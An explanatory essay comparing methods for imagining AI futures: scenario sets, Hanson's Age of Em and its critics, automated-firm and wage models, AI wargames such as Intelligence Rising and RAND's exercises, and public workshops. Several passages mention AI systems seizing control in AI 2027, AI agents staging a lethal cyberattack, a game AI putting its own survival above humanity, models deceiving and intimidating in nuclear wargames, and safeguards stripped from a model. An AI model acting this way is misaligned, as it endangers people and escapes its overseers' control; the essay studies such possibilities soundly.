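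Most policy sets stop around 2030. The UK government's scenarios end in that year, both Plateau endings finish in 2029, and the centre's Loss of Control ending runs only to 2032. Dator uses a horizon of 20 to 50 years, and Tegmark's twelve outcomes cover millennia. A short horizon suits officials whose decisions take effect within a few years, but it limits the sets to how AGI might arrive and leaves out the aftermath. In the Silicon Blackmail ending, a handful of companies control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them. The scenario stops before showing what a citizen would most want to know, which is whether this leads to Frase's rentism, to exterminism or to a revolt in 2035.

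One advantage of a near date is that the story can soon be checked against events. In Plateau, AI companies run short of good training data and progress stalls during 2026. In one ending, a last enormous training run disappoints, investors pull out, and by 2029 people see AI as just another tool. In the other, the run succeeds, a research collective breaks the safeguards on a rival's downloadable model, and a wave of automated cyberattacks follows. AI progress did not stall in 2026, so the story is already wrong, but this type of outcome is still possible because progress could level off in 2028 or 2035.

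### Can one world belong to several types?

Types need to be mutually exclusive if they are to have probabilities, because otherwise the same future can count twice and the total can exceed 100%. Frase's types overlap. In *A History of the Future*, Americans live under something like rentism while North Korea, which no longer needs its workers, lets much of its population starve, so the same future includes both rentism and exterminism. According to Szetela, Frase expects the real future to combine all four types and isn't interested in which is most likely. His types are useful for recognising tendencies, but asking for the probability of exterminism makes little sense without specifying where it happens and how many people it affects.

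A world can also move from one type to another. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders believe they have an Enslaved God. By 2029 the AIs run nearly everything and most people are content, which looks like a Benevolent Dictator. In 2030 the AIs turn out to be Conquerors. *AI 2040* moves from discipline to transformation when its pause ends. The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios allow for such changes better than the grids do, because some share the same opening text and separate only at a decisive event. Diplomacy and Arms Race, for example, follow the same course until 2027. The endings aren't always final either. In Unstable Pause, competition revives and the world may start to resemble Arms Race or Takeoff.

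Conquerors, Descendants and Self-destruction are permanent, so a society with any steady risk of falling into one of them will eventually do so. If Egalitarian Utopia had a 1% chance each year of ending in extinction, it would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries. Over the millennia that Tegmark has in mind, a duller society with a risk of 0.01% a year would be a far better choice, with about a 90% chance of surviving for a thousand years. Readers who picked their favourite from the twelve were comparing what each society would be like to live in, and could reasonably have chosen differently if they had known how long each would last.

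## Can social science describe a future AI society in detail?

Typologies describe each of many futures in a few sentences, but the economist Robin Hanson wrote a whole book about one. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a society of emulated human brains, or "ems", down to its cooling pipes and swear words. Hanson complains that professional futurists treat a single detailed scenario as almost taboo and prefer a small set that covers the main uncertainties. Baum (2017), in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, doubts that futurists would object, but calls the book by far the most detailed description of such a world.

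### One technology and standard theory

An em is a computer model of one particular person's brain. To make one, engineers would scan the brain, record its cells and connections, and run a model that reacts as the original would. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with Horgan, Hanson explains that engineers would need to know how each type of brain cell processes signals, but not how the cells together produce a mind.

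Hanson assumes that ems become cheap within about a century, that anyone with the hardware can copy them or change their speed, and that nobody understands brains well enough to alter them beyond a limited set of tweaks. He also assumes that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), a review, rates the assumption that intelligence stays hard to understand as the most uncertain. That assumption also keeps the world recognisable, because if researchers could redesign minds freely, findings about human behaviour would hardly apply to the workers.

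Hanson then takes one area of life at a time and applies whatever economists, physicists, sociologists or psychologists mostly agree on. When a theory needs a number, he picks the most likely value or a simple one. He usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation, and he doesn't discuss whether this world is good until near the end of the book. The Financial Times review, which Hanson quotes in *FT Reviews Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, says he deliberately avoids being "creative or contrarian". He told the podcast Future Thinkers that the book is much like a science fiction novel without a plot or characters.

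Hanson's treatment of rest breaks is typical. He cites research that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute and rest restores it at 1% a minute. Workers therefore need about a minute of rest for every ten of work, with breaks not much more than an hour or two apart. Hanson concludes that many em tasks will last about an hour. In his scenario, most em work is done by "spurs", copies that do one short task and then retire or end. Many spurs will therefore exist for only about an hour.

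### Why em wages fall

The book's central argument is that competition between copies pushes an em's pay down to barely more than the cost of running it. Suppose an em accountant costs $10 a day to run and earns $400 a day (both figures are invented). Anyone who runs another copy and charges $300 makes $290 a day. Someone else can then charge $200 and still make $190, and the price keeps falling until it barely covers the $10. Human accountants don't face this because their numbers can't grow this quickly, since each takes more than twenty years to raise and train.

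Many ems might refuse to work for so little, but employers need only a few talented people whose copies accept. Hanson estimates that once 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and engineers have 1,000 useful mental tweaks, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, or at most $40 a day in the example. Governments could prevent this by limiting copying everywhere, but Hanson thinks that would require surveillance that is hard to manage.

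A factor of four makes a large difference to how an em lives. An em on $10 a day can never stop working, while one on $40 could take most of the day off. Bayesian Investor raises the same problem by asking whether wages would be 1% or 50% above subsistence. But even the poorest ems don't go hungry or fall ill, and they spend their free time in beautiful virtual worlds.

Hanson considers em slavery possible but mostly unprofitable because wages would be so low. Someone who owned the accountant and kept all of a $12 wage would still pay $10 for hardware, so they would earn little more than if they hired the accountant.

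### Clans, speeds and cities

If a company can copy any worker, it will copy the best one. Hanson expects most wages to go to about 1,000 "clans", each made up of all the copies of one original person. Copies trust each other more than family members do today, so clans borrow money, accept legal liability and negotiate wages as units. Clans also keep records, so an em who is attracted to a member of another clan can check how earlier pairings between the two clans turned out.

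The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, which can range from about a millionth of human speed to a million times faster. Hanson expects a typical em to run fast enough to experience a thousand years in one calendar year. An em can retire on very small savings if it slows down enough.

The faster ems run, the closer together they have to live. A human takes about a tenth of a second to react, so an em running a thousand times faster takes a ten-thousandth. Light can make a round trip of 15 km each way in that time, which matches Hanson's limit on how far apart ems of this speed can be and still meet in virtual reality without a noticeable delay. Most ems therefore crowd into a few dense cities. Their computers produce so much heat that cooling pipes fill about half of each city's volume, carrying ice slurry in and nearly boiling water out. This part of the book depends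 much more on physics than on psychology.

Hanson estimates the economy's doubling time in two ways. The first starts from how long factories today take to make as much machinery as they contain, which is one to three months according to Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2016). The present economy grows far more slowly partly because factories can't make workers, but in an em economy they can. The second uses past doubling times, which Hanson's talk *The Age of Em* (it shares its title with his book) gives as about 250,000 years for foragers, 1,000 years for farmers and 15 years for industry. Growth therefore became about 250 times faster with farming, then about 67 times faster with industry. Another jump of either size would bring the doubling time down to between three and twelve weeks, though two past jumps are very little evidence for a third. The book uses the same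 method to get a range of one week to one month, and settles on one month.

At that rate, the economy grows about 4,000-fold in a year. When a reader asked what all these ems would be producing, Hanson answered that they would mostly produce what they need to exist, such as computers, energy and cooling. Humans can't earn wages, but if their investments keep pace with the economy, $10,000 becomes about $41 million within a year. Baum quotes the book's warning that people who own nothing are "likely to starve". The era lasts only a year or two of human time, and Hanson says little about what follows.

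### Is one unlikely world worth a book?

Hanson told Horgan that if the future deserves a hundred books on different scenarios, then every scenario with at least a 1% chance deserves one. He thinks the em world has at least that chance. This is a good reason to write about the em world, but it doesn't make any particular detail more likely. It also works best if other people write about the other scenarios, because otherwise readers may give the one well-described world too much weight.

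Baum emphasises that a detailed baseline also lets other analysts change one assumption and trace the effects. Someone who expects a worldwide limit on copying, for example, can find the step in the wage argument that the limit would invalidate, and then see which later conclusions fail. The short stories in a scenario matrix rarely include enough reasoning for a reader to do this.

### Do findings about humans apply to ems?

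Alexander admired the book but found it strange that anyone would try to predict the swear words of the far future. A long series of inferences is less likely to be right than any one of them. Hanson's best example of a successful long-range forecast is the engineer John Watkins's 1900 description of life a century later, but Alexander counted 28 predictions in it and judged only eight even somewhat correct. Watkins foresaw cameras that send pictures around the world, but he also expected strawberries as large as apples.

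The damage from a wrong step depends on how many later conclusions rely on it. If em wages stayed high, the predictions of long working hours and low profits from slavery would both be in doubt, but the 15 km limit would be unaffected. The book is therefore less fragile than an argument of the same length in which every step relies on the one before, but much of its social detail depends on the wage argument.

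Watkins also expected English to lose the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient. Alexander points out that Hanson reasons similarly when he expects competition to make ems adopt the most efficient institutions. These include prediction markets, which Hanson has promoted for decades. Baum, too, suspects that Hanson built his hopes for today's society into his picture of the ems. Baum also finds some of Hanson's evidence strained. For instance, Hanson cites an article about Amazon's data centres to support a claim about the benefits of large em cities.

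The most important objection is that ems might not behave like people. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), asks why employers wouldn't copy only humble workaholics who serve without complaint. If they did, most of Hanson's human detail would be wrong. Alexander expects employers to go further and use tweaks that work like perfect stimulants or let employers control a worker's sense of reward. He thinks such ems would not fall in love at all.

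Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that human habits exist because they helped our ancestors compete, and that many are still useful at work. Breaks raise productivity even in motivated workers, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and love helps people form and maintain relationships. This is a good argument against removing those traits in the first year of brain editing, but a weaker one over the thousand or more years that ems would experience during the era, with as many copies to experiment on as anyone could want.

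Caplan and Hanson also disagreed about whether employers would torture ems. On Econlib (2016), Hanson argued that threats of pain help only with routine physical labour and that nobody motivates the world's most productive people that way. Caplan answered that the research on this covers workers who can quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit and built a bomb quickly because they feared execution. An em whose employer controls its hardware can't leave either. The research may be sound but not apply to such ems, because the researchers had no reason to study workers who can't quit.

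Caplan thought the craziest claim in Hanson's book was that the economy would double every month. He argued that zoning rules or a shortage of one resource could slow growth, and that each doubling would run into new obstacles sooner than the last. He put the chance of monthly doubling at one in a million, even if ems exist. Hanson replied that people could have said the same before farming or industry, and that his book is about what happens once the obstacles are gone. Caplan's argument is more convincing, though one in a million is far too confident. A factory can copy its own machinery in a few months because the rest of the economy supplies its materials and power, but for the whole economy to double, the mines and power stations must double too.

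Caplan also argued that the speed at which ems live in the book undermines Hanson's hope that they will respect human property. He calculated that if each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of seizing that property, the risk per human year is about 40%. That result requires about 100 generations a year. If ems run a thousand times faster than humans and a generation lasts 25 subjective years, there would be 40 generations a year and the risk would be about 18%. Hanson answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and no guarantee.

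### Trained AI came first

Alexander doubted in 2016 that ems would come before other AI. He noted that Hanson had relied on informal conversations implying that human-level AI was centuries away, and had set aside surveys in which most AI researchers expected it within 50 years. Events have supported Alexander. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay, reports that the most advanced simulation of a whole organism is of a tiny worm, which can move but can't learn. The essay estimates that even if AGI arrived immediately, emulating a human would take at least another year or so. It relies on a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), which doesn't address whether an emulation would keep the original's personality. Hanson's scenario depends on emulations doing so, since its employers pay for a particular person's skills and habits.

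The first ems would also be expensive. The essay estimates that each would need 10,000 to 40,000 advanced AI chips to run at human speed. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, an em that needs 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour. Hanson's wage argument then works against the ems, because employers would hire trained AI for much less.

Hanson became more confident over time. He originally expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his assumptions held, and in at least 5% or 10% overall (quotations of the book differ). In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, on Overcoming Bias, he raised the overall figure to 80%. He argued that once ems can use the same hardware as other software, they will win back many jobs from it, and that the book will be useful even if they earn only 10% of the world's income. His argument requires that brains still beat trained AI at many tasks,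 but few such tasks remain if AGI can do nearly all intellectual work. Hanson was still presenting the scenario at a Foresight Institute event in 2026, according to the listing for *The Age of EM* (Hanson, 2026).

### Firms made of copies

*What fully automated firms will look like*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in January 2025, applies much the same method to trained AI and explicitly excludes emulations. It assumes that the successors of today's language models can do basically anything a human can, and describes what happens to a company when all its workers and managers are AIs.

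Patel, like Hanson, starts with copying. Google could run a million copies of an AI as good as its best engineer, or duplicate a whole team that works well together. Copies of one AI chief executive could replace Google's 30,000 middle managers and review every product decision. A central version could then absorb what all the copies had learned, which Hanson's ems can't easily do.

Patel predicts the size of such firms using a theory by the economist Ronald Coase. In this theory, companies exist because finding and hiring new people on the open market for every task would be costly, and they grow larger when internal coordination gets cheaper. Identical AIs coordinate very cheaply, so firms should become much larger. Patel doesn't expect a single firm to take over the economy, because a company that plans everything internally can lose touch with what customers want and needs profits and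 losses to correct it. Successful firms could also copy themselves exactly, so competition would improve companies much faster than it does now. Patel was only "25% sure" that all this was roughly right.

Patel and Hanson draw opposite conclusions from the idea that copies would trust each other. Patel expects that employees would no longer pursue their own interests at the company's expense, though he concedes in a footnote that the gap between AI managers and human shareholders would widen. Hanson expects clan members to favour each other so strongly that firms will need strict rules against nepotism. Who is right depends on whether the copies are loyal to the company or to one another, which Coase's theory can't settle.

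*Looking back from 2041*, a fictional retrospective, describes a slower transition. The first companies without human workers appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks with human boards. Automated management spreads over the next few years, but many firms keep people for physical jobs until cheap general-purpose robots arrive in the late 2030s. Patel describes what firms might eventually become but leaves out most of this transition.

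### Would human wages collapse too?

*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) applies a version of Hanson's wage argument about ems to humans who compete with AGI. It starts from a standard formula for an economy's output, Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ, where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, or a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ. Because a is less than 1, adding workers lowers the wage unless capital or technology also grows.

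Suppose labour's exponent, a, is 0.6 and capital's, b, is 0.4, and AGI multiplies the supply of labour by 100. If capital stays the same, the wage falls to about 16% of its old level. If capital also grows 100-fold, the wage doesn't change. But some resources, such as land, can't grow. If land's exponent is 0.1 and capital's is 0.3, the wage falls by 37% even when labour and capital both grow 100-fold, and technology has to improve by about 58% to bring it back to its old level.

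Barnett thinks technology may well keep wages up for years but can't improve forever. Human wages used to have a floor, because people who earned too little to eat died and the supply of labour shrank. AGI needs energy instead of food, so the new floor could be below what a human needs to survive. He puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100, and notes that people could still live well on dividends or welfare.

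A model with a different bottleneck, co-written by Konrad Kording and described on the podcast Justified Posteriors, gives a different result. It divides the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector, and output and wages level off even if the supply of AI grows without limit. Both models use ordinary economics, and choosing between them requires measurements that economists lack. *What remains scarce after AGI*, a set of notes on Patel's 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, quotes a complaint that there is no data on how demand for different goods responds to their prices. Without that data, nobody can say what people will buy more of when AI makes most things cheap, or where jobs might remain.

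### Which of Hanson's results carry over?

In a short 2016 piece on Econlib, Caplan argued that ems and other AI would differ little in practice. This holds for some of Hanson's results but is clearly false for others.

| Hanson's result | What it depends on | With trained AI |
|---|---|---|
| Digital labour costs little more than the hardware it runs on | Cheap copying and competition | Holds if several suppliers compete |
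| Copies of a few originals do most of the work | Copying is cheaper than training | Holds, with a few models in place of 1,000 clans |
| Fast minds crowd together | The speed of light | Holds for work that needs constant rapid contact |
| The economy doubles every month | Factories that make their own workers | As doubtful as before |
| Humans live on capital | Cheap digital labour and secure property | Plausible, but the timing is disputed |
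| Workers marry, worship and swear | Human minds | Fails |

Hanson expects wages to take a larger share of world income in the em era, because ems are workers and at least some of them are paid. The opposite may happen if trained models do the work instead, because companies would pay the owners of the models and chips, and that payment counts as income from capital.

The fall in price also depends on rivals being able to run another copy. If one company owns the only model that can do a job, it can charge far more than its running costs because nobody can undercut it. Hanson's thousand clans would compete for work, but a handful of AI companies might not.

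## What do role-play exercises and wargames add?

Whether a handful of AI companies would undercut one another or quietly share the market depends on what each expects the others to do. Hanson and Patel had to settle such questions with theory. In a tabletop exercise, a group of people works them out by playing governments, companies or AIs and acting out a crisis or transition under a facilitator. The military version, called a wargame, dates back to eighteenth-century Prussia.

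Intelligence Rising is one of the oldest role-play games about AI. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019) describe its first two years, when they held more than 30 events for groups of 3 to 70 people. The game has since split into five versions, including an online game and an educational board game, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page from CSER, a Cambridge research centre.

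### How a game runs

In the early, free-form version, players chose their own roles and could attempt anything. A game had four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. In every turn the players negotiated, then chose some actions in private and some in public. The facilitator decided the outcomes, sometimes with a random number generator, and opened the next turn with a "world update". Players had to pursue their role's aims within realistic limits, but without too much caution. As a rule of thumb, one in ten of a player's actions should be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening.

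A debrief followed the last turn. The facilitator revealed what had been secret, and the players judged how well their roles had done, said what had surprised them and recorded any rulings they disagreed with.

A later version has firmer rules and eight roles: the presidents and defence chiefs of the United States and China, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet and Tencent. Each organisation has a limited stock of AI "talent" to divide between research and products. Research follows a technology tree, in which earlier discoveries unlock later ones. Players roll one die for each unit of talent they assign to a project. A running score called "world chaos" tracks global instability.

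Here is how one turn might go. The events are invented, and so is the rule that a project succeeds if at least one die shows a five or a six.

It is 2029. In the negotiations, the American and Chinese presidents agree to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. Alphabet has four units of talent. It publicly puts one into a medical product and privately puts three into a more general AI, which gives the general AI about a 70% chance of success (1 − (2/3)³). China's defence minister privately orders spying on Alphabet.

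The dice favour the private project, and the facilitator rules that the spies learn that it exists but not its purpose. The world update mentions only the nuclear agreement and a rise in unemployment. In the next turn, the Chinese players suspect a weapon. They can't ask about it without admitting to the spying, so they start a secret project of their own and drop their planned talks on AI safety. A race has begun, although nobody wanted one or broke the agreement.

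The people playing China had to decide how to react to Alphabet's project without knowing that it was harmless. An author could have written the same story, but would have chosen China's reaction already knowing this.

### What players do that authors might not

Psychological research gives some support to this argument. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who found that both experts and novices forecast decisions in conflicts very poorly when asked to imagine themselves in the other side's position. When people played the roles and interacted with each other, their group decisions matched the real ones much more often. A lone author usually reads the data from one position, but an older experiment found that people given identical data made significantly different forecasts depending on the role they had to play.

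This evidence comes from real conflicts with known outcomes, between parties whose interests people broadly understood. It supports using a game rather than one person's guess to predict how the US would respond to China next year. It is much weaker support for using a game to predict how either country would behave alongside a superintelligence, because nobody knows what their interests would be then.

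The clearest pattern in Intelligence Rising is that players failed to coordinate. In almost all games with the firmer rules, they kept putting all the resources they could into developing more advanced AI, even when they didn't know how valuable it would be and earlier advances had already caused problems. Yet cooperation on safety helped every player and was often necessary for a good outcome. Players cooperated more easily when they started early, or when an accident or a dangerous new technology gave them a common threat. When they had too many lines of research to choose from, they chose at random, took the first one that seemed good enough or fixed on a single distant goal.

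Those findings came from a small number of games. By 2024 the facilitators had run 43 games over four years, almost 200 hours of play, and had drawn lessons from them. *AGI multi agent alignment simulation*, a later project that compares its own results with these lessons, lists several: players form blocs along national lines, races are destabilising, and supply chain disruptions cause instability and slow AI but don't stop it. The lessons are the facilitators' reflections on games they ran themselves, and a facilitator who believes that races end badly will tend to rule that way during play and later remember those outcomes.

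The AI Futures Project reports that more than a dozen exercises with hundreds of people informed its scenario, *AI 2027*, and it has now run a game based on it over 30 times. Play starts in April 2027 of the story, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The designers chose this moment because they consider it the last point at which their story is close to a robust prediction. After that, they expect governments to consider extreme moves, and the games diverge. Cyberattacks happen in every game, an invasion of Taiwan in some, and a third world war in a few.

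Two variants of this game show how much can depend on who acts first. In one, which resembled Plan A from *AI 2040*, the humans won easily. In the other, China was the government that feared AI and wanted a pause, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and little to offer an American government that didn't want a deal. Even trading partners such as Brazil wouldn't back its proposal, because they were afraid of opposing the United States. A writer sympathetic to the Chinese plan might well have given it a few allies. But these were single games, and the players of China may have been too timid, so another group might have pressed for a deal earlier and got one.

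### RAND's "Day After" games

RAND uses games to find out what a government would need in a crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to sixteen people meet for two hours, usually playing the senior officials who advise an American president on security, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. They discuss one crisis over two turns, while notetakers record which judgements their advice depends on and what they wish the government had prepared.

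In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. Players who suspected China wanted to prepare for war, perhaps over Taiwan. Players who suspected terrorists wanted a coalition that included China, and those who suspected a rogue AI wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do all three at once. A week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own were responsible. Some of the advice, such as isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised, made sense whoever was to blame.

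Players split differently in the Two Moonshots scenario, in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year and an American company then says it has already reached it. Predd and colleagues found that players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or counter China's, while those who worried most about safety would give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Players had the same briefing but gave opposite advice because they held different beliefs about the advantage of being first.

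RAND writes both turns in advance, so the players' advice in the first turn can't change the second. This makes the runs easier to compare but removes the chain of reactions that the other two games are designed to produce.

| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 3 to 70 at early events | 8 to 14 | 10 to 16 |
| Length | 4 to 5 hours for the board game | 4 hours | 2 hours |
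| Period played | 4 to 16 years in the early version | From April 2027, a few months per round | One crisis, 12 to 18 months from now |
| What decides the next turn | Players' actions, dice and the facilitator | Players' actions and the facilitator | A script |

It is unclear how long a game needs to be. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the creators of Intelligence Rising, told Axios in *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that attempts at a much shorter version had failed, and his team finds the board game more instructive than the online one. But a player whose AI Futures session lasted more than six hours thought they had learned about as much from an hour and a half of another AI wargame.

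### How much can a game prove?

Avin and colleagues acknowledge that in free-form play the outcome depends heavily on how the facilitator thinks the world works. Firmer rules make such assumptions visible but don't remove them. In Intelligence Rising, talent has only two official uses, AI research and AI products, so a player who wants to slow down has little use for it. The finding that players nearly always keep building therefore partly reflects the rules. In the AI Futures game, a dice roll helps decide whether humanity survives. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler recalls playing the AI and rolling dice to learn its values. The AI wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival before the good of humanity.

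The players in these exercises are not a representative sample. Of the 50 participants in the four runs of Robot Insurgency, 33 were analysts from RAND or other research organisations. In one run, eleven of the twelve players were analysts, and in another all eleven were current or former officials. RAND looked for people who worked on AI or national security, then followed their recommendations. In Intelligence Rising, most players had some idea of what an American president wants, but many had little idea of what the head of an AI lab does. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* also concedes that its roles are nearly all powerful ones, and it has none for workers who have lost their jobs.

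Larger games can represent more interests. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* describes The Endgame, in which about 40 people play roles that include venture capitalists as well as AI companies and the Chinese government. But the game master then has to rule on everyone's actions.

Running the same game many times helps less than it seems to, because games with the same designers, rules and facilitators aren't independent. If the results of any two games have a correlation of r, then n games give about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising would be equivalent to about eight independent games if r were 0.1, and about three if r were 0.3. Nobody has measured r, but results can become correlated when a team adjusts its scenario between runs, as RAND's team did to sharpen the discussion. The AI Futures Project's games informed *AI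 2027*, and its current game starts from a situation in *AI 2027*, so players who reach a similar ending don't independently confirm the scenario.

A single game can still be good evidence that something is possible. If twelve informed people who want to avoid a war start one anyway, a planner has found a route to war that deserves attention and can look for the decision that would have blocked it. But if seven games out of ten end in war, that doesn't mean the chance of war is 70%. RAND is careful about this, and Girven, who works on its games, describes their aim as preparedness. By October 2025 RAND had run 52 games across nine scenarios, for more than 1,400 player hours, and its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page now gives the total number of games as in the hundreds. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that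 ten runs of one scenario, with 119 participants, produced a list of things to build, including better biological surveillance and early warning.

### Why the games stop early

Most AI Futures games end when someone develops superintelligence. Despite their name, RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that players must assume is otherwise much like today's. One free-form game in Cambridge, with three players as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, did reach 2035. Unemployment was 17.1%, but people were mostly content because of a basic income, and China was about to found a small city on Mars. The game ended just after AGI arrived, when sources' confidence in its safety ranged from 25% to 75%.

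The method partly explains this. Avin and colleagues say role-play works best when, among other conditions, decision-makers are in conflict and outcomes depend on how their choices interact. A race to AGI fits these conditions well. Daily life once people no longer need jobs depends on millions of small choices, which a dozen players can't act out. Adler, who played the AI in the game, gives another reason. As the AI improved, he had to play something much cleverer than himself, and his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's.

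RAND's economic games come closest to depicting life after AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 of them, played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could quickly eliminate whole categories of jobs and overwhelm the safety net. The report concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. Officials can use these findings to decide what to prepare, but the players were still managing an emergency, and a society that had lived with AGI for ten years would be debating different issues.

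### Would AI players help?

With language models as players, a designer could run a thousand games overnight, changing one assumption at a time. The models could also let far more people take part. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* proposes a version in which one person plays, say, the American president and models play everyone else. The eventual aim is to reach millions of players. This seems a promising way to teach people how an AI race might feel.

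It is more doubtful that such games would be better evidence. In *AGI multi agent alignment simulation*, Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, and Gemini and DeepSeek's model play their own developers. They compete for computing power, money and influence, a year at a time. But a model may not decide as its developer's board of directors would. Its training data may also include descriptions of Intelligence Rising, so reproducing that game's patterns would only weakly confirm them. A thousand runs of the same few models also have much more in common than 43 groups of people do, which raises r.

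Models do leave a fuller record. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) had leading models play rival nuclear powers that could signal one intention and act on another. The models wrote about 760,000 words of strategic reasoning and tried both deception and intimidation. That text may not explain why they acted as they did. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute, and argues that nobody yet knows what causes such players to escalate. If the cause is the wording of the instructions or the kind of stories in the training data, the result has little to do with how governments behave.

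Another problem, Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, is that even a model that mirrored human decision-making wouldn't capture how weird people are. This matters because surprising reactions are the main reason to hold a game. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists a "failure of strategic imagination" among five ways these games can go wrong, and points out that a model's words can determine both what a player attempts and what happens in the simulated world. He would not let such a game inform policy without a safety case, a documented argument that outsiders can check. For now, he would use open-ended wargames to test the models.

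A model may be best suited to playing the AI. A human player like Adler has to imagine how an AI would behave, while a model's choices are at least those of a real AI. But a 2026 model playing a 2030 superintelligence, like a human player, has to act as something smarter than itself.

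## What do members of the public imagine when asked?

The role-play games mostly recruited analysts and officials, and almost all the roles were powerful. Participatory futures work instead recruits members of the public. Organisers teach them the basics of a technology and ask them to describe a day or an object from a future society. The group then works backward from that future to choices that someone has to make today.

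### Six hours at a table

Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues (2025) give an unusually full account of such sessions in *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues*. In July and August 2024 they held workshops in Nigeria, Japan and Germany on the future of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The workshops lasted six hours in Nigeria and Germany and three and a half in Japan.

After short talks on how AI works, participants formed groups of four to seven, each with a facilitator. To make sure everyone had tried the technology, each group used a chatbot to write a greeting card to the groups in other countries and an image generator to illustrate it. Each group then read summaries of local news stories, including some about failed AI projects, and chose education, public services or the arts as its subject.

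Each subject came with a what-if question, which for education was what would happen if personal AI learning companions became the new standard. Groups wrote the direct consequences on sticky notes, then the consequences of those, up to four steps from the question. When they ran out of ideas, the facilitator handed out cards about risks already seen in real systems. Members voted for the consequences most worth discussing and rated how likely and how serious each one was.

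Next, the group agreed on an aim and identified who would benefit, who was responsible, who might obstruct it and who might lose. One Nigerian group wanted learning to be easy to access, with less plagiarism and fraud, and wanted the government to develop AI tools specifically for Nigeria. The Nigerian worksheets list booksellers and people who can't afford mobile data among those who might lose. One proposal was an AI unit inside the Ministry of Education. Finally, each group described its future as if it had already arrived, then worked backward to find the steps that led there, a method called backcasting.

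### Snapshots, backpacks and horizons

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, runs "futures literacy laboratories", which focus less on measures. Miller's *Futures Literacy Laboratories in practice* divides them into three phases. Participants first describe what they expect in a particular year and then what they hope for, usually as a snapshot of one day. In the second phase, they describe daily life in a world that breaks their usual assumptions, such as one where schools hardly matter but learning is central to everything. In the third, they compare the two pictures and form new questions.

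The aim is for people to notice what they had taken for granted. Someone who pictures life after AGI as their present job with shorter hours might realise in the second phase that they had assumed jobs would still exist. Facilitators usually don't ask for a shared vision, and try to record unusual views as well as common ones.

Design fiction starts from objects. The Near Future Laboratory's *General Seminar S07/E01 After Action Report* (2026) describes a session that treated the summary of *AI 2027* as a "creative constraint, not a prophecy". Participants asked what would make its claims feel ordinary to people living in that world, and made everyday things from it. The EU Policy Lab's *Many futures, many voices* (2026) describes a workshop that opened with four backpacks supposedly left behind by young Europeans from 2040. Some participants objected to going through other people's belongings.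 Objects give a group something specific to argue about, but the people who chose what went in the backpacks had already decided a good deal about what 2040 would be like.

In the three horizons exercise, a group draws three curves on one chart. The first shows today's way of doing things, which declines over time. The third shows the future the group wants, which starts small and grows. The second shows the innovations in between, which may help the new system or prolong the old one. If the subject were income, the first curve might be wages, the third a public dividend and the second a wage subsidy.

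### What people said they wanted

The largest exercise of this kind is Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations that the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project runs with about a thousand people at a time. (Hohendanner's workshops belong to a separate project with a similar name.) Participants explain their answers and vote on each other's explanations. Global Dialogues is closer to a survey than a workshop, because participants often choose between futures that the organisers have written.

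The eighth round came closest to a post-AGI world. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, 1,041 people in 64 countries chose between two societies in which AI handles most tasks. 52% preferred the "Guaranteed Jobs Society", where people work shorter hours in better conditions, and 39% preferred the "Guaranteed Income Society", where work is no longer central. The jobs society led in every region with a reasonable sample, though only by 47% to 41% in North America. People who chose jobs talked about purpose, stability and social connection, and some feared that idleness would lead to crime and drugs. People who chose income said they could do meaningful things without having to work to survive.

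Only 27% of these people said their current job met their own definition of a good one, although 67% thought it made a meaningful contribution to the world.

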